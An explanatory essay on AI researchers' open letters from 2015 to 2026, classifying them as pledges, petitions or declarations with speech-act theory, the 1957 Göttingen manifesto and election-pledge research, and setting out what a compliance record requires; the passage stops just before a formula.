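# Pledges and petitions in AI researchers' open letters: which can be held to a track record

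## What are AI researchers' open letters, and who signs them?

An open letter is a published text that people endorse by adding their names. Since 2015, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have signed several, first about weapons, then about the dangers of very capable AI systems, and most recently about what their own employers and the US government should do. The signers include professors, chief executives and company engineers. Many people with no connection to AI also sign the letters that are open to anyone.

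Suppose thirty residents of a street where cars drive too fast write to the council asking for a lower speed limit. Their letter is a petition, because it asks somebody else to act or to stop acting. Each resident who puts their name to it is a signer, and the party they want something from, here the council, is the addressee. If the residents instead sign a promise to drive at no more than 20 miles an hour themselves, they have made a pledge (in full, a self-binding pledge), because the promise concerns their own conduct. If they only post a notice stating that speeding is the worst danger to children in the neighbourhood, they have made a declaration, which states a belief without promising or requesting anything.

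AI researchers have written letters of every one of these kinds, and sometimes two kinds in one text. Seven come up most often:

- July 2015: the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), in favour of a ban on offensive autonomous weapons; 34,378 signatures.
- July 2018: the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), a promise to have no part in such weapons; 5,218 signatures.
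- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a call for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems; 31,810 signatures.
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, one sentence on the risk of extinction from AI.
- October 2025: the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a call to prohibit, until certain conditions hold, AI that far outperforms people at essentially every mental task; at least 71,390 signatures.
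- February 2026: "We Will Not Be Divided", from Google and OpenAI employees to their own leadership, on military and surveillance uses of AI; nearly 900 signatures by 10 March, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- July 2026: *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from employees of AI companies to the US government, on tools for slowing AI development; more than 1,300 signatures by early August.

These are the months in which the letters became public, and they do not always match the dates on the organisers' own pages. *FLI Open Letters*, the Future of Life Institute's catalogue of all its open letters, dates the 2015 letter 9 February 2016. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) recorded at the time that the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced it at a conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. The weapons pledge is dated 6 June 2018, but it launched on 18 July, according to *AI Companies,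 Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018). The superintelligence statement's page is dated 22 September 2025, about a month before the Future of Life Institute began promoting it in public. These discrepancies are minor, but measuring what happened "since the letter" requires a start date.

### Who organises the letters, and who signs

The Future of Life Institute was involved in four of the seven letters. It is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works on the large-scale risks of powerful technologies, and its president is the physicist Max Tegmark. For the 2015 letter, it helped organise the effort, hosted the text and checked the signatures. For the 2023 pause letter, its staff wrote the text in consultation with Russell, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several other nonprofits. According to the institute's *FAQs about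 FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the other signers had no part in the drafting and first heard of the letter when someone invited them to sign.

A signature usually means agreement, sometimes only loose, with somebody else's wording. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the AI company Stability AI, signed the pause letter and then wrote on Twitter that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. The institute responded to such cases by saying that signers need not agree "a hundred percent". Partial agreement seems reasonable for a petition, but it would be odd for a pledge.

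The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, instead kept its text to 22 words to attract people who would balk at signing anything longer or more specific, and this worked. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical nuance. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) listed him first among those who signed this letter but not the earlier one. The heads of the other two leading AI laboratories, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also signed.

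Letters from company employees were organised more loosely in 2026. "We Will Not Be Divided" was organised by people who described themselves as unaffiliated with any AI company or political group, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. It was written while the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI over uses of AI that Anthropic had refused to allow. *Pacing the Frontier* had more institutional backing. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it, according to Allwork.Space's *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reported. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so a fair number of those asking for help with slowing AI development also set its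 pace.

Organisations can sign too. When the 2018 pledge launched, Conn counted 2,400 individuals from 90 countries and more than 160 organisations from 36 countries. The organisations included Google DeepMind, University College London and the robot maker Clearpath Robotics.

The same people often sign several letters, in many cases after changing employers. Anca Dragan signed the 2018 pledge, then the 2023 extinction statement as a computer science professor at Berkeley, and then *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 as Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment. Between the 2023 and 2026 letters, Dawn Song went from Berkeley to Meta, and John Schulman from OpenAI to a company called Thinking Machines. A vice president at Google can do, or refuse to do, things that a professor can't, so anyone following what became of a letter's signers has to keep track of their job changes.

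### What signing costs

Signing an open letter requires almost nothing of most people. A visitor can join the 2018 pledge by typing a full name into a web form, with no fee, contract or deposit. The form was still open years after the launch, and the number of signatories has roughly doubled since the launch.

People who work at AI companies may have more to lose, and some of their letters suggest this. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns about risk, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who responded with an open letter. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company's handling of their dismissal had left former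 colleagues afraid to speak. Dent (2026) highlighted this "chilling" effect in the Engadget article *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

That episode is poor evidence that signing a petition gets anyone fired. By Korbak and colleagues' own count, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which OpenAI had endorsed. But an employee deciding whether to sign something their employer has not endorsed would probably still think about the episode.

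### How organisers collect and check signatures

The pause letter is the standard example of an open letter that attracted false signatures. The institute had prepared it under embargo, so that journalists could see it before the public, but someone shared it on social media too early. Anyone could use the sign-up form, and false names appeared almost at once. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* listed impersonations of Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. In *FLI open letter*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that the supposed Xi had misspelt "People's Republic of China".

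The institute has confirmed the core of this. Anthony Aguirre, one of its officers, told Gorrell in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake, and that his colleagues had removed them and tightened their checks. Altman's name then appeared a second time, and the rapper Ja Rule's appeared near the top of the list. The institute stopped displaying new signatures while its staff caught up. In its FAQ of 31 March 2023, it acknowledged that some people had been "incorrectly and maliciously added" and said that all the names at the top of the list were now genuine, which is a much weaker assurance than one covering the whole list.

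Checking signatures generally makes the list of signers more trustworthy but slower to publish. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggested confirming prominent signers by email, and guessed that this would delay their names by 6 to 48 hours. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety took a similar approach to the extinction statement. Signers had to confirm a work email address, and staff decided which names were notable enough to publish, so new names appeared slowly and some supporters complained.

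The Future of Life Institute now describes two levels of checking. Every published signature goes through an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and a review by a staff member. For a "verified" signature, the institute has also contacted the person directly, or the person has publicly confirmed signing. In a letter with tens of thousands of names, this means the famous signatures are reliable, while the rest are only as reliable as the email addresses used to sign.

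The institute has published two different signature totals for the superintelligence statement. It has given 71,390 on the statement's own site, including 5,000 from a parallel petition run by the campaign group Ekō, and 134,015 elsewhere on its pages. The totals may differ only because the pages were last updated at different times.

In employee letters, where signers work matters more than who they are, so organisers can confirm employment and leave names off. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported that everyone who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" was a verified current employee of Google or OpenAI, and that about half had chosen to stay anonymous. The list then had a little over 450 people, nearly 400 of them from Google. A day or so earlier, Axios had counted about 160 from Google and 40 from OpenAI, and noted that Google's parent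 company employs nearly 200,000 people, which put the Google signers at under one in a thousand of that workforce.

*Pacing the Frontier* also let people sign anonymously. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signers a day after publication, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 within the week. A copy of the public list made on the first day, 28 July 2026, provides a fixed starting point (akrolsmir, 2026). It has 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Anthropic employees account for 533 of them, OpenAI's for 330, Google's for 191 and Meta's for 62. An anonymous entry consists of the word "Anonymous" and an employer. A few of the named entries are not much more informative because they give only a single word, such as "Jun" or "Moye".

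A little under a quarter of the signers withheld their names from a petition that two of the largest employers had endorsed, compared with about half on the letter urging Google and OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon. In late 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees criticised their company's AI plans in a letter to its chief executive. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) described the signers as unnamed. As one would expect, the more a letter opposed the employer, the larger the share of signers who withheld their names. Three letters are weak evidence for a rule, though, and their organisers may have offered anonymity in different ways.

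Anonymity does little harm to a count of a letter's signers, but it does more harm later, because outsiders can't follow up on people whose names were never published. A few years later, a reader may want to know whether the signers behaved as they said they would, or whether the addressee did what they wanted, and may find no record of either.

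## How can a pledge be told from a petition?

A letter's title is a poor guide to what its signers have done by signing it. Philosophy of language offers better tools. In lectures published as *How To Do Things with Words*, J. L. Austin sorted utterances by what a speaker does in making them. He put promising, vowing and pledging in a class he called commissives, whose "whole point" is to commit the speaker to a course of action. He put petitions in a different and very broad class, alongside advice, orders, pardons and vetoes. Austin told his audience that none of this was "in the very least definitive".

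John Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* rebuilt Austin's scheme for classifying illocutionary acts, the things people do in speaking, such as promising or ordering. Searle complained that Austin had no consistent principle for sorting them and had actually classified English verbs. He kept Austin's commissives almost unchanged and created a separate class, directives, for attempts to get a hearer to do something, including ordering, requesting, begging and advising. He used the name "representatives" for utterances that commit the speaker to the truth of something, though philosophers now usually call them assertives.

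In Searle's terms, a pledge is a commissive, a petition is a directive, and a declaration is an assertive. Searle used the word "declaration" differently, for utterances such as "You're fired", which become true when the right person says them. AI researchers' declarations are not of that kind, because the researchers hold no office that would let them ban a weapon by announcing that it is banned.

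Searle separated his classes partly by direction of fit, meaning whether the words have to match the world or the world has to match the words. His illustration, which he credits to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, is a man in a supermarket with a shopping list and a detective who follows him and writes down everything he takes. Both finish with the same list. If the detective wrote "bacon" but the man bought pork chops, the detective can correct the word. If the shopper comes home with pork chops when his list said bacon, changing the list won't help him. Signers who get a fact wrong in a declaration can correct it, as the detective can, but they can't repair a broken pledge or an ignored petition by rewording it.

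Pledges and petitions have the same direction of fit, so they can be told apart by who has to act. Searle writes a directive, such as a petition, as !↑W(H does A) and a commissive, such as a pledge, as C↑I(S does A). Here ! and C mark the point of the act, the arrow means that the world must come to match the words, W and I are the speaker's want or intention, and A is a future act by the hearer H or the speaker S. The grammar also shows who has to act: "I order you to leave" unpacks into "I order you" and "you will leave", while "I promise to pay you" unpacks into "I promise you" and "I will pay you".

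Searle would have liked to merge the two classes to make his scheme tidier. Colleagues suggested that a promise is a request to oneself, or that a request puts the hearer under an obligation, but he couldn't make either idea work.

Wording alone doesn't settle whether a statement is a pledge or a petition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction or an order. Searle thought verbs were a good guide to the speech act but "by no means a sure guide", so a test can start with the verb but can't rely on it alone.

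### A test for each sentence

1. Find the main verb and its subject. "We will not" usually introduces a pledge, "we call on" a petition, and "we believe" a declaration.
2. Ask whose act would fulfil the sentence. If the sentence is simply true or false, and nobody has to do anything to fulfil it, it is a declaration.
3. Ask whether a signer could perform that act alone. If so, the sentence is a pledge. If somebody else has to act, it is a petition, or at most a hope.
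4. Label the sentence, and only then the letter.

The third step catches sentences that merely look like pledges. A resident who signs "we will drive at no more than 20 miles an hour" can keep that promise whatever the neighbours do. "We will make this street safe" has the same subject and the same verb form, but a resident could drive slowly all year and still see a stranger's car hit a child. That sentence states an aim. (A pledge that takes effect only if enough others sign is different, because the signer still controls what happens once the condition is met.)

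A single sentence can determine how a whole letter is classified. Most letters consist largely of assertions, because signers have to explain why they are writing, so classifying letters by the majority of their sentences would make nearly all of them declarations. A letter with one request and two pages of argument is a petition. If it also contains a pledge, it is a mixed letter. A letter is a declaration only if it contains neither a request nor a pledge.

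### A worked example: Göttingen, 1957

On 12 April 1957 eighteen nuclear scientists, including Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Max Born, published a statement against arming the new West German army with nuclear weapons. The University of Göttingen's *The “Göttingen Manifesto”* names Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker as its main author. A week earlier Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had described tactical nuclear weapons as "especially harmless weapons".

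Most of the text, which appears in English in the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*, consists of assertions. The signers write that a tactical nuclear weapon has an effect similar to the Hiroshima bomb's, that one hydrogen bomb could make an area the size of the Ruhr uninhabitable, and that they know of no technical means of protecting a large population. Whether these claims are true doesn't depend on what anyone does next.

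The sentence about policy is best read as a petition in the mild form of advice, which Searle counts as a directive. The scientists disclaim any ability to make concrete suggestions to the great powers, then say they believe that a small country like Germany would best protect itself, and promote world peace, by voluntarily doing without nuclear weapons of any kind. Although the verb "believe" makes this literally an opinion, it recommends a definite act that only the West German state could perform, and that state's government was considering the opposite.

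Historians and institutions have mostly read it that way too. The Max Planck Society's *Scientists unite for peace. The Göttingen Manifesto against nuclear weapons* describes it as addressed to the federal government and urging Germany to desist. The historian Robert Lorenz classifies it as a political manifesto in which the professors turned to the public. These descriptions are compatible, since a public petition is meant to be read by the public as well as by whoever it is addressed to.

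In the German *Text des Göttinger Manifests* (1957), the signers state that none of them would be prepared to take part in any way in producing, testing or using nuclear weapons. This is a pledge because it concerns their own actions and each of them could carry it out alone. But it is weakly worded, because "wäre bereit" ("would be prepared") describes a disposition rather than making a promise.

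The translations differ in ways that matter for checking compliance. The university's English version has "work on" where the German has "take part in", and it omits "in any way". *Göttingen Declaration, April 12, 1957* (1957) keeps both phrases. A physicist who spent one afternoon advising a weapons programme would have broken the German pledge but arguably not the university's version of it. The translations differ even more on the closing clause, about peaceful nuclear energy. In the university's version, the signers "would like to" continue working on it, which is a wish, while in the other they "will participate", which is a commitment. The German "wir wollen" can mean either.

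The Göttingen declaration is therefore both a petition and a pledge, despite its usual name. Whether West Germany gave up nuclear weapons should be recorded separately from whether the eighteen scientists avoided working on them.

The scientists had first sent a private letter to the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss. The passages that Kollert (2000) reprints contain a narrower refusal, covering only work on German production of atomic weapons, and a conditional pledge. The scientists assured Strauss that they would keep their approach to him confidential if he could give a binding assurance that their worries were groundless. The verb they used, "versichern" (to assure), is much closer to a promise than "wäre bereit".

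### Ten letters on AI

Most AI letters are shorter than the Göttingen text and easier to classify. The table below adds several to those already described. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is a list of principles with more than 900 individual signers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* (2026) is a campaign led by online video creators. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (November 2026) criticises the AI company Anthropic. The quotations for the letters on licensing and to world leaders come from the Future of Life Institute's own summaries.

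| Letter | Operative phrase | Addressee | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, Future of Life Institute, 2018 | "call upon governments"; "we will neither participate in nor support" | Governments, for the request | Mixed letter |
| Pause Giant AI Experiments, Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | "We call on all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" | AI labs, then governments | Petition |
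| Statement on AI Risk, Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | None | Declaration |
| AI Licensing for a Better Future, Encode Justice and Future of Life Institute, October 2023 | "calls for the implementation of three concrete US policies" | US policymakers, by implication | Petition |
| Letter to world leaders, The Elders and Future of Life Institute, February 2024 | "call on decision-makers to urgently address" | World leaders | Petition |
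| Statement on Superintelligence, Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | Governments, by implication | Petition |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | "AI companies must provide clear, accurate and honest representations" | AI companies; lawmakers by implication | Petition |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | "We request that the U.S. government support an international effort" | US government | Petition |
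| Team Human, 2026 | "we call for a global slowdown through international agreements" | None in the text; lawmakers, according to the sign-up form | Petition |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement*, November 2026 | "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" | None | Declaration |

Of the well-known letters selected here, only the 2018 weapons pledge commits its signers to anything. Pledges seem to be rare, though the exact proportion in this selection means little.

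The Pro-Human AI Declaration is a petition despite its title. One of its principles is that the development of superintelligence should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. The 2025 superintelligence statement makes almost the same demand, with "we call for" in place of "should". Elsewhere the declaration uses the language of a law: "Developers and deployers bear legal liability for defects". Because this line appears in a list of principles for regulating AI, it is a demand that legislators would have to act to meet, rather than a description of current law that could be true or false.

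The 2023 extinction statement doesn't say who is to act or what they are to do, though it too contains the word "should" and could be read as an implicit request to governments, particularly because it compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If a government opened a small office for AI risk, nobody could say whether it had done what the signers wanted. The Center for AI Safety said the statement was meant to open up discussion and create common knowledge of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. A declaration can do that if it is public and enough people sign it. The laboratory heads who signed it did not commit themselves or their companies to do anything.

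The statement on Anthropic is harder to classify. In most of it, the signers accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". These are assertions, which readers can check for truth. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, describes Anthropic as the statement's target, but the signers neither address the company nor ask anything of it. The difficulty is the last clause, where they write that "we must reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power. This sounds like a call to action, but no particular act would count as rejecting, and a reader could do it by holding an opinion.

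The statement contains no request to investors to stay away from Anthropic's stock market flotation, so it would be a mistake to score it as a failed petition. Readers might infer such a request from the timing. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement on 18 November, and the flotation raised more than $81 billion the next day, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

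### Wording that is hard to classify

"We support" is probably the hardest phrase in open letters to classify. Austin thought that to support something is partly to commit oneself to a line of conduct, but he also noticed that "I favour X" can mean voting for X, taking up its cause or merely applauding it, depending on the context. Searle removed "favor" and "intend" from the list of commissive verbs. His stricter approach works better for open letters. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, attached a note to the Pro-Human AI Declaration saying that it "supports the spirit" of the principles. It is hard to think of anything the institute could do that would clearly contradict this. Signers who wrote "we support a ban and will vote only for candidates who back it" would be pledging how they will vote, but still only giving an opinion on the ban.

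Even the sign-up form for the 2018 weapons pledge invites visitors to add their names "to express your support". Someone filling it in could easily think they were applauding other people's promise. (The word "support" in the pledge itself causes separate trouble.)

In a sentence with "we should", "we" may not mean the signers. The 2018 text says that "we should not allow machines to make life-taking decisions", where "we" means humanity. A few lines later, in "we will neither participate", it means only the signers. A quick check is to replace "we" with "the undersigned". The promise keeps its meaning, but the sentence about machines becomes absurdly narrow because it was meant to apply to everyone. "We must reject" in the statement on Anthropic becomes too narrow in the same way, which is another reason not to read it as a pledge.

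A signer can also belong to the group that a petition addresses. Emad Mostaque ran an AI company when he signed the call on all AI labs to pause. Asking himself to pause wouldn't have amounted to promising to. Searle couldn't make the idea of a promise as a request to oneself work, and this letter asked for something that no single company could do. The full text, copied online as *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, says that the pause should "include all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs can't arrange one quickly. A line saying that his own company would stop would have been a pledge, but the letter had none. This doesn't settle whether his signature carried some unstated commitment.

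John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, came close to a pledge without making one in his comment on the *Pacing the Frontier* statement's site. He wrote that he would "like to see labs start designing these mechanisms voluntarily", before the US government gets involved. This is a wish about labs in general. Since he holds a senior post at a lab, he could at least have said what he would do to get such work started there.

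Labels on campaigns and in headlines add to the confusion. Team Human's website calls its sign-up section "the pledge", but signers only call for a slowdown through international agreements and don't promise to stop using AI or do anything else. The addressees appear only in the form's small print, which says the Center for AI Safety will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

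Press reports can also misstate what a petition asks for. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story about *Pacing the Frontier*, said staff had urged the US government to slow AI development. But the signers had asked for support in developing the tools that would make a slowdown possible. If the government funded those tools and never used them, the signers would have got what they asked for, but a reader who had seen only the headline would think they had failed.

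### What a promise adds to an intention

Neither the Göttingen scientists' statement nor the 2018 weapons pledge contains the words "we promise", although the 2018 text includes an invitation to "join us in this pledge". The omission may matter. Austin wondered whether stated intentions belong in the same class as undertakings, and compared the gap between them to the gap between urging and ordering. He still thought that saying "I declare my intention" commits the speaker to something.

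In *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, van Roojen quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of how a promise differs from a stated intention. Promising to be there at ten o'clock amounts to saying "I will be there at ten o'clock to help you. Trust me." The promiser invites the other person to rely on the intention, knowing that it matters to them. If an engineer tells a friend that she doesn't plan to work on weapons and then changes her mind, the friend may be surprised but has no grievance. If she signs a public pledge not to, she is asking people to count on her.

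It is less clear which people a pledge in an open letter is owed to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), the duty to keep a promise is unusual because the promiser owes it only to those who received the promise, whereas we owe everyone the duty not to harm them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that a promise gives its recipient temporary authority over the promiser's conduct in that one matter. If you promise me a lift home, for example, I have the right to require you to drive me. David Owens, who more recently defended a similar view, argues that people want this authority for its own sake.

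The scientists' private letter to Strauss shows how this works when the recipient is known. If he had given the assurance they wanted, he could have complained if they then made their approach to him public. They also told him that they refused to build weapons, but this was a warning. He could hardly have complained if they had changed their minds, and would presumably have been glad.

The 2018 pledge has no named recipient. Its signers "opt to hold ourselves to a high standard", which sounds like a resolution made among themselves. In his chapter *On Promises*, the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius distinguishes a bare assertion, which doesn't bind; an engagement, which binds the speaker but gives no one the right to demand that it be kept; and a promise, which does give someone that right. The pledge seems to fit the second category. Thomas Aquinas, also discussed in the Stanford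 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treated a vow as a promise to God that other people may witness. On that model, the public witnesses a pledge and can say that a signer broke it, but the signer didn't owe it to them.

Not every theory of promising leads to that conclusion. Some philosophers ground the obligation in the expectations a promise creates, and others in a joint commitment between the parties. On either view, the other signers may have a real complaint, especially one who turned down a weapons contract because thousands of colleagues had said they would do the same. If a public pledge is owed to anyone, it is probably owed to them. Anyone can point out that a signer has gone to work on autonomous weapons, but a stranger who never relied on the pledge probably could neither demand that the signer stop nor release the signer from the pledge.

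## What must be true of a letter before anyone can keep score?

People who argue about whether an open letter "worked" are often arguing about different records. A compliance record is evidence of whether the signers did what they pledged. An outcome record is evidence of whether what they petitioned for happened. Some letters also contain predictions, which can leave a forecasting record, or evidence of whether the predictions came true.

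The residents worried about speeding could create any one of these records without the others. If they promise to drive at no more than 20 miles an hour all next year, a neighbour with a speed gun can check on them, but the council has no request to grant or refuse. If they ask the council for a lower limit by June, anyone can check the road signs in July, however the residents themselves drive. If they write only that a car will kill a child on the street within two years, they have made a forecast. If they do all three, they might keep their promise, get nothing from the council and turn out to be wrong about the danger.

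In the 2018 weapons pledge, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the signers say what they won't do, ask governments for rules against the weapons, and warn that a single group acting alone "could too easily spark an arms race". The warning is nearly useless for scoring because "could" is compatible with either outcome and the signers give no date. People also issue warnings in the hope of being wrong. If governments had banned these weapons and no arms race had followed, it would be unfair to call the signers bad forecasters. To be scored, a forecast needs a date, an event that a stranger would recognise, and some indication of how the prediction changes if people heed it.

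### How political scientists score election promises

Political scientists have been counting kept and broken election promises since at least the 1960s, but much of the early work was poor. *Do They Walk Like They Talk?*, a review of 18 articles and chapters from four decades, found that parties kept 67% of their promises on average. It also found major weaknesses in most of the studies, including the lack of any working definition of a promise, and without one the average means little.

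Royed's *Testing the Mandate Model in Britain and the United States* (1996), a comparison of the Thatcher and Reagan governments, became a model for later definitions of a pledge. Thomson and Costello's *Governing together in good and bad times* (2015) follows it, defining a pledge as "unequivocal support for a specific action or outcome that is testable". It also requires the statement itself to supply the criteria for judging it, so that researchers don't make them up afterwards. This requirement excluded a promise in the 2002 manifesto of the Irish party Fianna Fáil to "actively support the development of industry-based research capacity", because tax breaks, subsidies and direct public funding could all have counted as keeping it.

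*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016), the largest study of this kind, uses a similarly narrow definition. A pledge must name one particular thing that the party will do or bring about, and evidence must be able to show whether it happened. The study covers 18,743 pledges from 54 election campaigns in 12 countries. "We will ensure that our government shows respect for families" is rhetoric by this standard, despite its firm language, because nobody could establish that it hadn't happened.

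These researchers do, however, accept soft wording such as "we support" and "we favor" if the thing supported is definite enough. This seems to conflict with Searle's decision to remove "favor" from the verbs of commitment. But a party is asking for the power to act, so when its manifesto supports a tax cut, it is telling voters what it will do if elected. The signers of an open letter aren't running for office, so their support for a ban remains an opinion. A definition adapted for open letters should keep the testability requirement but no longer accept verbs like "support" and "favor."

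Once they have a list of pledges, the researchers code each one as fully, partly or not fulfilled. Ireland's Progressive Democrats promised in 2002 to cut the top rate of income tax from 42% to 40%. The rate had fallen to 41% by 2007, so Thomson and Costello coded the pledge as partly fulfilled. The fulfilment rate depends heavily on whether such pledges count. Between 1977 and 2011, Irish governing parties fulfilled 32.2% of their 1,783 pledges in full, and 44.9% at least in part.

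Thomson and colleagues count a partly fulfilled pledge as fulfilled in their main analyses. This is sensible for pledges to cut taxes but would be a bad rule for pledges to abstain. A researcher who turns down nine weapons contracts and accepts the tenth has broken a promise to have no part in weapons. For such pledges, the "partly fulfilled" category would be better used for disputed cases, such as the physicist's one afternoon of advice under the Göttingen pledge.

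The researchers also tested whether different people would reach the same verdicts. Nine of them independently looked for pledges in part of the Canadian Conservatives' 2008 manifesto. Together they found 99, and average agreement between pairs was 74%. Separately, seven researchers judged whether governments had fulfilled 40 randomly chosen pledges, and average agreement was 93%. Thomson and Costello, describing what appears to be the same exercise, report that all seven agreed on 27 of the 40.

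So the coders found it harder to agree on what a party had promised than on whether it had delivered. But judging delivery was easier in this test than in real scoring, because the specialist on each country gave the other coders the same evidence. They would presumably have agreed less if all seven had gathered the evidence separately.

*Narrow but underdetermined*, a critique of this research, argues that even the narrow definition leaves coders much discretion. They may give different weight to different parts of a sentence, and some words mean different things to different audiences. When an open letter contains only one sentence of pledge, coders don't have to search for the pledges, but they may still disagree about what the sentence means. Two people should therefore write a list of what counts as a breach before looking at anyone's career, then use it to code the signers' conduct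 independently.

This is worth the trouble because general impressions of who keeps their word can be badly wrong. In 31 of the 33 countries in one international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that their members of parliament try to keep their promises. But Thomson and colleagues found that governing parties had at least partly fulfilled 59% of their promises.

Voters don't apply the researchers' test either. *When Is A Pledge A Pledge?* (2021) reports experiments with about 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Denmark, who counted a statement as a promise if it seemed sincere and realistic, whether or not anyone could check it. Politicians have some reason to take advantage of this, because breaking a vague pledge is electorally safer than breaking a precise one, according to *Promises Made, Promises Kept?* (Thomson and Schneider, 2026). People who draft open letters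 don't face voters, but they may also be tempted to be vague, since vague wording is easier to sign.

### What a compliance record needs

An open letter can have a compliance record only if its signers pledge a definite act that is within their power and covers a set period. The signers must also be identifiable, their conduct must be observable, and they must have had a chance to break the pledge.

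The signers of the 2018 pledge "opt to hold ourselves to a high standard" and say they will not participate in the development, manufacture, trade or use of the weapons. A scorekeeper can look for participation in any of these activities. Without them, the sentence would fail for lack of a definite act, as the promise about respect for families does.

Signers need the power to do what they pledge, because otherwise the record measures luck or influence. Thomas Aquinas, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that a man directs others by commanding, and by promising "directs what he himself is to do". British Conservatives promised to cut net migration to the "tens of thousands", but the result depended on European free-movement rules, employers who wanted foreign workers, and the world economy. Thomson and Schneider regard that pledge as doomed from the start. An engineer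 who promises that her company will never sell to an army is also promising something she doesn't control, unless she runs the company.

Power also affects how whole records compare. *Expanding retrospective voting to pledges* notes that the British Conservatives kept more than 90% of their pledges between 1987 and 1992, while Austria's Freedom Party, in coalition from 2000, saw only 24% of its commitments enacted by 2002. The Conservatives governed alone, while the Freedom Party had to bargain with a partner, so the gap is not a reliable measure of honesty. Similarly, the same pledge may be much easier to keep for a professor who chooses her own projects than for a junior engineer whose manager assigns them.

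Election pledges cover a period that ends at the next election. Open letters often set no end date, and the effect depends on what the signers promised. If they promised not to do something, a breach can show up at any time, but a signer who has complied so far could still break the promise later. If they promised to do something, no one can show a breach, because a signer who has done nothing can always say she is about to. The first kind of promise can still be given a dated interim score, such as "no known breach as of this day". For the second kind, the drafters need to set a deadline.

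The conduct also has to be observable. Nobody can inspect a disposition like the one in the Göttingen text, and even a definite act can be hidden. A clean public record is weak evidence that someone has kept a promise never to work on classified weapons projects, because governments try hardest to hide that work. A promise not to take a job at a particular company is much easier to check, because people usually say publicly where they work.

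A scorekeeper also needs to be able to identify the signers. *Pacing the Frontier* is a petition, so its 267 anonymous signers haven't promised anything that needs checking. If they had signed a pledge instead, no outside scorekeeper could check whether they kept it, and in practice the same would be true of the person who signed as "Jun". A full name is better, but it isn't always enough to follow someone through several changes of employer. An affiliation at the time of signing helps to separate people who share a name.

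A compliance record depends on the exposed signers, those who have had a real opportunity to break the pledge. For a weapons pledge, these might be people who received a job offer, a grant or a contract for such work. Without that opportunity, keeping a pledge is no evidence of restraint, just as someone who doesn't own a car will keep a promise not to speed. The political scientists make a comparable distinction when they report governing parties separately from parties that stayed in opposition and never had the power to carry out their manifestos.

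Exposure is probably the hardest condition to establish, because refusals leave little trace. A researcher who turns down a defence contractor over the phone has kept her pledge, but there may be no record of it. A scorekeeper can use a broader definition of exposure, such as working in a field where offers of that kind are common. This includes some people who never received an offer, which makes the signers look better. The scorekeeper has to settle on a definition before starting to count.

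### The arithmetic of incomplete evidence

Suppose that e signers were exposed, that a scorekeeper managed to observe the conduct of o of them, and that b of those observed were in breach. The other e − o exposed signers are unknown. At best they all kept the pledge, and the total number of breaches is b. At worst they all broke it, and the total is b + (e − o). Dividing both by the number of exposed signers gives the range in which the true breach rate must lie:

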